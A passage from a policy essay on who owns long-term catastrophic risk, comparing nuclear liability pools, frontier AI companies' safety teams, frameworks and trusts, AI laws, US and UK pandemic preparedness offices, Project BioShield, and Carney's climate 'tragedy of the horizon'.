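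Private insurers were similarly unwilling to cover nuclear power in the 1950s. In 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability, and in 1975 it added a shared pool. Each US nuclear site must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident at one site costs more, all US reactor operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Operators don't pay into the pool in advance, so it needs no large reserve.

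The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the operators' position well. But they probably worried less about paying for another company's accident than about the public turning against every plant.

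The pool is also small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $150 billion, about ten times what the American pool could pay. Victims would depend on Congress for compensation above the cap, so operators still have too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

An AI pool would have fewer members and potentially larger claims. If five frontier developers each pledged $20 billion, they could cover a tenth of a $1 trillion harm, the same share that the single company could cover in Shavell's problem. Each would have to pledge $200 billion to cover all of it, more than Anthropic had on hand before its listing. A pool with smaller pledges could still pay for moderate accidents and give rivals a reason to inspect one another. Membership would have to be compulsory, because a careful developer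 has little to gain from promising to pay for a careless one's accidents.

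## Who inside an AI company answers for later harm

Even a company that expects to pay for later harm needs somebody whose job is to prevent it. Frontier developers have given this job to research teams, senior officers, committees and trusts. OpenAI has tried all of these except a trust, and several of its attempts ended quickly.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team a four-year goal and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was an unusually strong commitment to work on a distant risk, because it combined resources with a goal well beyond any product plan.

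Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to its 20%. Its allocation came from an ordinary company budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

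The promise was also too vague to enforce. One source told Fortune that nobody explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first with most of it in the last year. It also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, that 20% would have been under 7% of the total by July 2024 and about 0.25% by the end of the four years.

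OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to help the whole company meet its safety goals. There is a reasonable case for this, because researchers who work alongside a product team can influence what it builds. A similar argument supports putting safeguard money inside each weapons programme. But no single team was then responsible for the four-year goal, and the people who inherited the work had their own quarterly priorities.

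### Readiness, mission and preparedness

OpenAI's later teams had similar fates. Its AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. OpenAI reassigned the team's other members.

A month earlier, OpenAI had created a mission alignment team to promote its aim of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the moves and that a spokesperson attributed them to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.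 That may well be true, but a long-term duty has to continue through routine reorganisations.

Among OpenAI's staff, the head of preparedness comes closest to a risk owner, because the job specifically covers catastrophic risks. Aleksander Madry took it in October 2023. Less than a year later, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning (TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024. By April 2025 he had chosen to leave the role and become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI advertised the post that December with a salary of $550,000 (Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’*, 2025). In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

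The first two heads of the team OpenAI created for catastrophic risk each stayed about nine months. In the earlier weighting model, an official who expects to stay that long and stops caring on departure gives a harm one year away about a quarter of full weight, compared with two-thirds for the manager of a US weapons programme. Real people don't stop caring when they change jobs, and Candela helped prepare a new version of OpenAI's safety framework before he left, but most of a year then passed before the next appointment.

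### Who can stop a release

A safety framework should matter more than any one team, because it assigns duties to positions that remain when people leave. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. The three frameworks below date from July 2026, April 2025 and September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
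|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Who advises | Internal experts, sometimes outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders | Internal safety and responsibility staff |
| Role of the board | Receives each risk report and decision; must approve some | Its safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | Not specified |
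| How often | Risk reports every 3–6 months | When a model may reach a risk threshold, or when the committee asks | When a model may reach a risk threshold |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the most specific about who is responsible. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, oversees whether safety work has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The chief executive and the officer make the final decision on each risk report and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The decision needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. A second opinion is sensible there because a company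 under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, was the officer in November 2026. He had also held the post until October 2024, when he handed it to Jared Kaplan, another founder. Founders tend to stay, which helps with both tenure and handover. They also own a lot of shares, so McCandlish would lose heavily if a model caused a scandal that lowered the share price. But a long delay could cost him money too, and nobody would ever know whether it had prevented anything.

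OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release but can't block one. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so they advise the chief executive while depending on his team for reappointment. OpenAI has also said it may "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections, as TechCrunch notes.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, names bodies instead of individuals. An earlier version of its framework listed three internal councils, joined by "and/or", that might approve a response plan, so an outsider who wanted to know who had accepted a particular risk would first have to ask which council had met.

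### Dates and capabilities

A framework also needs a trigger, and a date is easy to check. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months, and Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy log that it once finished three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. But dangerous abilities don't appear on a schedule, and a company that reports every six months could release two or three models between reports.

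A capability trigger should follow the danger more closely than a fixed date. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company must write a new risk analysis whenever it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It must also write one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. But the person who makes that decision usually works for the company that would bear the cost of the analysis.

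In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind combined the two approaches. It aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of further training progress. This combination is harder to game, because a company that underestimates its model's abilities still has to test the model again when the date comes.

### Anthropic's research threshold

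Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is the most important capability trigger to have been tested so far. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second route has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.
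- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a model's effective scale normally grows by a factor of g each year, it must grow by a factor of g² at the doubled rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective scale normally grows by a factor of 9 and would grow by a factor of 81 at the doubled rate.

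In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. It expressed less confidence in the private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two and that it thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

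METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97 and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In the example above, that would mean 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold, a difference far too small to measure reliably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

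Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks, as Zinner traces through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, in the same amendment that said it might soon meet the threshold, it added that it had been late to notice one before. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

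The word "expect" made that declaration possible, and it was a good choice. METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the date the verdict covered. In that time, a company progressing at twice its old speed would have made more than seven months of progress at the old rate. If new security takes a year to build, a trigger that depends on observation starts the work too late, but one that depends on a good forecast may start it in time.

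Forecasts, however, are much harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

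### What meeting the threshold changes

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability threshold. The company dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. If a model reaches the threshold now, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to check them for suspicious behaviour, test its models' tendencies systematically, and improve its internal attempts to break its own safeguards. It must also publish reports on its progress and submit them to outside review. It separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

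Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That could happen, but if every developer reasons this way, none ever pauses, and the old promise was valuable partly because it didn't depend on anyone else. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety. The first commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

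The weaker consequences may have made the declaration easier. If crossing a threshold means stopping work, the people who judge it have a strong incentive to decide that a borderline result, such as 1.97 against a threshold of two, falls short. They can be candid more easily if crossing it only means more security and reporting. A company that wants both candour and strong consequences needs someone else to make the judgment.

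Anthropic also rewrote its definition of the threshold in April and July 2026. The July version clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if AI had made that rate dramatically faster than it would have been otherwise. The company argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This is fair, but the change made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, which is some evidence that it was not avoiding the question.

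### Outside reviewers

METR is the closest Anthropic has to an independent watchdog. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions. By August, METR had access to unreleased models' scores, internal training data and the researchers, so the criticism seems to have led Anthropic to share more information.

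The terms of review also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, though it did neither. For the work published in November, METR could at least say when Anthropic had redacted something important. A company can also decide not to invite a reviewer back. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and can ask for a review itself, which gives reviewers some protection.

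### Boards and trusts

Anthropic created the trust to preserve its public purpose after its managers leave. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose most of the board and, according to Anthropic's share filing, can generally remove the directors they chose. Their first two choices were Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

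Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with little focus on AI safety, and the first two choices fit that description. He also concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them, so the trust will take control only once enough founders have gone. That might suit a harm expected in 2050, but if the 2027 forecasts are right, the founders will still be in charge then.

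Under the trust's original design, trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors. Two of the first five left within a year of the trust's announcement, one to join the US government's AI safety institute. The trust can last for decades, but what its trustees know about a slow-moving danger depends on how well their predecessors brief them.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's business. The foundation has a four-member Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that this committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security.

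On paper, the committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter has as clear a power to stop a model as any internal body at a frontier developer. It is hard to judge how the committee has used that power, because Kolter declined in November 2025 to say whether it had ever halted a model. Critics also objected that, apart from Kolter, the foundation and the business had the same directors at the time of the restructuring. To stop a release, a director might therefore have to overrule a decision they had approved in their other role.

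OpenAI's history suggests that employees can also limit a board's power. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not enforce its decision when employees could take their skills, and much of the company's value, to Microsoft. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's employees. Employees at both companies own shares that a long pause might make less valuable.

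The table gives rough ratings on the tests of ownership, based on public documents.

| | Authority | Money | Information | Time in post | Personal consequences | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's leaders | Own research only | Vague promise | Good | 10 months | Weak | Poor |
| OpenAI's head of preparedness | Mostly advisory | Unclear | Good | About 9 months for each of the first two | Weak | Poor |
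| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Strong, shared with the chief executive | Oversees resources, no fixed budget | Strong | Long for a founder | Large shareholding, which cuts both ways | Fairly good |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors | Unclear | Regular briefings | One-year terms in the original design | Reputation | Trustees choose successors |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt a release | Unclear | Can demand reports | No published minimum | Reputation | Committee continues |

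### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a risk owner. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter commits signatories to defining who oversees the most serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. They also commit to giving those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

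This commitment would make it harder for a company to make a promise like the one to Superalignment and then forget it, at least if the team had one of those roles. But the code does not set a minimum time in the role or require a departing owner to brief a successor. The underlying duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion.

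California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish their own framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Staff who assess these risks are protected from retaliation and can report concerns anonymously, and directors receive updates every quarter. This helps with the information test because bad news can reach directors even if a manager would rather not hear it.

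A company can legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

The first public dispute came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied because those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. Companies write their own frameworks, and SB 53 gives them some reason to word them loosely.

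New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like the other two laws, it fines the company, so an executive who ignored a danger and has since left would pay nothing.

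## Pandemic preparedness and the offices that were meant to own it

Laws that assign responsibility for AI risk are too new to show whether that responsibility lasts. Governments have been assigning responsibility for pandemics for much longer, and the years between outbreaks show whether anyone still holds it.

### Alarm and neglect

An outbreak briefly removes the problem of short planning horizons, because the harm is happening now. Legislators vote for emergency money, a president or prime minister sets up an office, and somebody writes a plan. After the outbreak ends, the emergency money runs out, and any replacement has to compete in the annual appropriations with programmes whose results people can see. Experienced staff find other jobs, and a new government inherits a plan it didn't write. People who work in public health often call this the cycle of panic and neglect.

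American preparedness grants show the slow part of the cycle. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress greatly expanded funding to help states and hospitals prepare for emergencies. The hospital programme received about $515 million a year at its peak in the early 2000s. By fiscal 2024, despite the Covid pandemic, that had fallen to $240 million, and the drop is larger after adjusting for inflation.

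The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave another $654 million that year to public health departments, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). HHS wants these two programmes to build 19 capabilities, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen. But GAO found that HHS doesn't collect or analyse information on whether the recipients have them. This makes the grants easy to cut, because HHS can't show what almost $900 million bought.

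### What voters reward

Politicians may let preparedness fade because they get no credit for it. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, who compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they added up relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, over the three years before each election. In simplified form, their model was

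Vote = county + year + b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × previous vote + error

Vote is the share won by the president's party, and the model uses logarithms of damage and spending per person. The county term removes lasting differences between counties, and the year term removes anything that affected the whole country. The model therefore measures whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual.

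Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When Healy and Malhotra left out one election at a time, their estimate of the effect of preparedness spending (b₃) ranged from −0.189 to 0.007 and was never significantly different from zero.

They then estimated the value of preparedness by comparing each county's disaster damage with preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles. An extra 1% of spending was associated with about 0.13% less damage, or 0.11% after they controlled for earlier relief and damage. They calculated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total, so much of the benefit would come too late to help the president who funded it.

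Federal spending followed the voting pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election, while preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Part of that fall reflects a shift towards preparing for terrorism. Including grants to fire departments brings preparedness to $3.55 per person before the 2004 election, still about a twentieth of relief.

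The $15 figure is based on property and crop damage, mostly from programmes dealing with floods, fires and storms, so it is not an estimate for pandemics. Spending meant to improve the emergency response had no detectable effect on that damage, which is unsurprising because a well-trained rescue team saves people more than buildings. But much of pandemic preparedness is spending on emergency response.

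Voters can behave like this without being short-sighted. Relief often arrives as a payment from an obvious source, while a flood wall protects everyone a little, may not be needed until another president is in office, and prevents damage that nobody ever sees.

Later research has supported the finding about relief more than the finding about preparedness. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) studied Germany after the Elbe flood of 2002 and found that the government's response raised its vote share by about seven percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of the gain lasted until the 2005 election. But *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024) points out that most such studies don't measure spending on prevention.

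Gilens and colleagues think the public supports prevention more than is often assumed. They ran two large national surveys, one of 2,932 American adults, and covered disease as well as natural disasters. Large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for relief and other programmes. Respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief, and some brought up prevention before the researchers mentioned it. Actual ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

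Earlier surveys fit this fairly well. When Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief, the median respondent gave 48% to preparation. The public may therefore like prevention but rarely hear about it, and Gilens and colleagues suggest this explains why their results differ from Healy and Malhotra's. Surveys and ballot measures tell people about the policy, whereas voters in a presidential election would have to find out for themselves that somebody had strengthened a levee.

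Politicians also seem to underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to fund preparation or publicise it, so voters get little chance to prove the belief wrong. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short argues that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more. The surveys used hypothetical candidates and a non-random sample, so relying on them carries some risk for an official. Still, they suggest that publicity could earn preparedness some of the credit it now misses.

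### The White House pandemic office

After the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence in the National Security Council, the president's security staff. In May 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, merged it into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction, and the head of the global health directorate left. Critics later accused the White House of abolishing its pandemic office less than two years before Covid. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied that the experts and the work had stayed. Even if they had, the White House no longer had a senior director whose main job was to prepare for epidemics.

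Obama's staff left the next administration a pandemic "playbook", and it received a briefing on the document in its first year. *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (Benen, 2026) quotes Politico as saying that the playbook then went "onto a shelf".

President Biden restored the NSC directorate in 2021, but a later president could easily have merged it again. Congress tried to create something more permanent. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, passed in December 2022, required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, with a director chosen by the president. The office opened in the summer of 2023. It coordinated the response to outbreaks such as mpox and bird flu, mapped government spending on drugs, vaccines and tests, and wrote a new playbook.

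NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts the office's peak staff at 15 employees, while an article for Think Global Health by one of the office's former leaders gives a figure of more than 20 experts.

| Date | People in the office |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 at the peak, or more than 20 |
| January 2025 | 6 |
| End of June 2025 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 1, plus a biosecurity specialist at the NSC |

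The six who remained when President Trump returned had all left within about five months. Accounts differ on who was supposed to lead them. NOTUS reports that the administration appointed the biosecurity expert Gerald Parker to run the office. The former leader writing for Think Global Health says it never did, and that Parker ran the NSC's biosecurity directorate until he resigned in July 2025. His departure left no senior White House official with pandemics as their main job.

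The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner, a former deputy head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in charge of it. She was on loan from HHS. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC. Benen writes that the office had a staff of two, but only Brenner worked in it.

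A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions" in partnership with the agencies. This is reasonable in principle, since presidents need some freedom to organise their staff, and the NSC did much of this work without a separate office before 2023. But three councils sharing a duty is a good example of Thompson's problem of many hands. One former official said that the agencies sometimes need somebody to "break the tie and say who's in charge".

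Missed deadlines are better evidence than complaints from former staff. In 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to "gain-of-function" research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and gave the White House science office between 90 and 180 days to produce new rules. More than a year later the office had not released them, even though they were meant to help prevent a pandemic and the president himself had asked for them. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible at the science office and the National Security Council.

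It is also unclear which plan the government would follow in an outbreak. The new playbook went to the NSC when the office emptied. One former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably got the playbook out since then, but didn't know how the administration was following it. In July 2026 American Oversight (2026), a campaign group critical of the administration, requested records to find out. Two months later, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies.

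On 10 November 2026, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director of the pandemic office, and listed the separate post of global health security coordinator as vacant. On 30 November the administration made her acting head of the FDA, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Either she has left the pandemic office after less than five months, or she is running it alongside the agency that regulates the country's medicines and much of its food.

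Congress can create a post, describe its duties and pay for it, but it can't make a president fill it with someone who has the time and staff to do the work. The 2022 act required the office, yet nobody faced any consequences for leaving it empty for a year. Congress could have discouraged such neglect, for example by naming an official who automatically takes over when the post is vacant, or by withholding some other White House funding until the president appoints a director.

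Even then, the pandemic office would be easier to leave empty than Naval Reactors, because a vacancy may cause no visible trouble for years. A vacancy at Naval Reactors would cause trouble within days, since the Navy can't operate its submarines for long without somebody to approve the work on their reactors.

### Britain's lead departments

The British government assigns each major risk, including AI, to a single lead department, which is responsible for it on behalf of the whole government. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) leads on pandemics. This looks like a sound way to avoid the problem of many hands, because everyone knows in advance which ministry has to prepare.

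In its first report, published on 18 July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, called for abolishing the model for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect most of society at once. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* sets out the main findings. Many people had thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world, but it had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, through a "labyrinthine" system. More than 235,000 people had died with Covid by the end of 2023, and Hallett concluded that better preparation might have avoided some of the human and financial toll.

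The Inquiry objected to lead departments mainly because they lack authority over other departments. A pandemic can close schools, courts and borders, but a health minister can't order the ministries that run them to prepare. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that "too much was asked of DHSC" in the early days and that ministers should have recognised a whole-system crisis sooner. Hallett therefore wanted the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the rest of the government, to take the lead. It would monitor other departments' preparations, help them fix problems, and report failures to a committee chaired by the prime minister or deputy prime minister.

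She also proposed an independent body, set up by law, to assess how well prepared the country is, and described this as the most important of her ten proposals. The government replied on 16 January 2025. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, compared the reply with the proposal.

| The Inquiry's recommendation | The government's reply |
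|---|---|
| Abolish lead departments for whole-system emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge | Keep them, but give the Cabinet Office a greater role |
| Create an independent statutory body, with an interim version within 12 months | Independent advice is essential, but no commitment to the body |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Hold one in autumn 2025, with no commitment to repeat it every three years |
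| Publish the findings of each exercise within three months | Aim for three months, but allow up to 12 for the largest exercises |
| Bring in "red teams" from outside government to challenge plans | Strengthen red teams, with no mention of outsiders |

Ministers also kept a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the benchmark for building general capabilities. The Inquiry had wanted the government to plan for a wider range of scenarios and to assess long-term risks alongside short-term ones.

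Much of what the government has done since then concerns how it would manage an emergency once one had started. UK Government (2026), its March reply to the Inquiry's second report, lists the main changes. Officials rewrote the central crisis manual, the Amber Book, in April 2025, and it now recommends two Cabinet committees for a major crisis, one for strategy and one for operations. Officials have also drafted an operational plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out who will decide what, and they track their promises to the Inquiry on a public dashboard. The list does not include the independent body, and the lead departments remain.

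The promised exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025, nine years after the previous national pandemic exercise, Cygnus. Officials had completed only eight of Cygnus's 22 recommendations by June 2020. Without a commitment to repeat the exercise, a future government could easily leave another nine-year gap.

There is a good case for keeping lead departments. DHSC employs the specialists, pays for the stockpiles and deals with hospitals every day, so it is more likely to notice a problem than a small team at the centre. If ownership moved to the Cabinet Office, DHSC might also start to treat pandemics as somebody else's job. The centre of government has a short planning horizon too. Before Covid, the Cabinet Office was coordinating preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic planning.

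The same pattern holds in the United States. The central office lost its last employee about two years after it opened, while the preparedness grants run by HHS have shrunk but lasted for more than two decades. A department with its own budget line and grant recipients who complain when the money stops is much harder to empty than a team the president can dismiss at will.

None of this gives DHSC authority over schools or borders, so Hallett was right that it can't own the whole risk. The government's compromise could work if DHSC answers for what it controls and the Cabinet Office can make other ministries correct their failures. It could also leave the two blaming each other when a plan fails.

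An independent watchdog would make that harder, so the government's hesitation over the new body is the weakest part of its reply. Ministers argued that they must remain responsible for policy and for allocating resources, but the body the UK Covid-19 Inquiry proposed would only advise, assess and recommend, so those decisions would stay with ministers.

### Ten years of money for vaccines

Funding for preparedness has sometimes outlasted the alarm that prompted it. In 2004, a few years after the anthrax letters, Congress set up Project BioShield and gave it about $5.6 billion in advance to buy treatments and vaccines against biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological attack over ten years. Companies had little reason to develop a new smallpox vaccine, for example, because the disease no longer existed outside laboratories and the only likely buyer was a government that budgeted one year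 at a time. Setting aside ten years of funding made the government's promise to buy such products more believable.

Later Congresses cancelled or moved roughly two-fifths of the money committed to BioShield, some of it to prepare for pandemic influenza. But in 2007 the US government had signed a BioShield contract with the Danish company Bavarian Nordic for 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine that was safer than the old one for people with weakened immune systems. The FDA approved it twelve years later, in September 2019, for both smallpox and mpox, a related disease.

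In May 2022 mpox began to spread in the United States, which recorded about 30,000 cases over the following year. A vaccine already existed. In two American studies published in 2023, Deputy and colleagues estimated that two doses reduced the risk of disease by 66%, and Dalton and colleagues estimated 86%. Both studies compared people who had caught mpox with similar people who had not. Vaccinated people may also have behaved more cautiously, which could inflate the estimates, but few preparedness programmes can offer such direct evidence of their effectiveness.

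The stockpile was in much worse shape. Almost all of the 20 million doses had expired, and only about 2,400 usable doses were in the country when the outbreak began. Officials had let the old stock run down while they waited for a freeze-dried version that would last longer. The government owned more vaccine in Denmark, but much of it was still in bulk and had not yet been put into vials, so clinics in several cities ran out that summer.

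## Climate laws and offices that try to bind later governments

An outbreak interrupts neglect because people fall ill and ministers have to respond. Climate change builds up over decades, so each government can leave the expensive decisions to the next one. Some countries have tried to prevent this with laws and offices meant to hold later governments to a plan.

### Carney's tragedy of the horizon

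Carney (2015) gave the speech *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* to insurers at Lloyd's of London while he was governor of the Bank of England. He argued that the worst damage from climate change will come after the period most decision-makers consider, so it will fall on future generations and the present one has no direct incentive to prevent it. The business and political cycles are too short to include that damage. Central banks look about two years ahead when they set interest rates and about a decade ahead when they watch for financial crises. By the time climate change falls within those periods, it may be too late to act, because warming depends on the total emissions built up so far.

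Carney left climate policy to governments. He proposed that companies disclose their emissions and their plans for a low-carbon economy in a consistent form, so that investors who saw the danger could move their money before the damage occurred.

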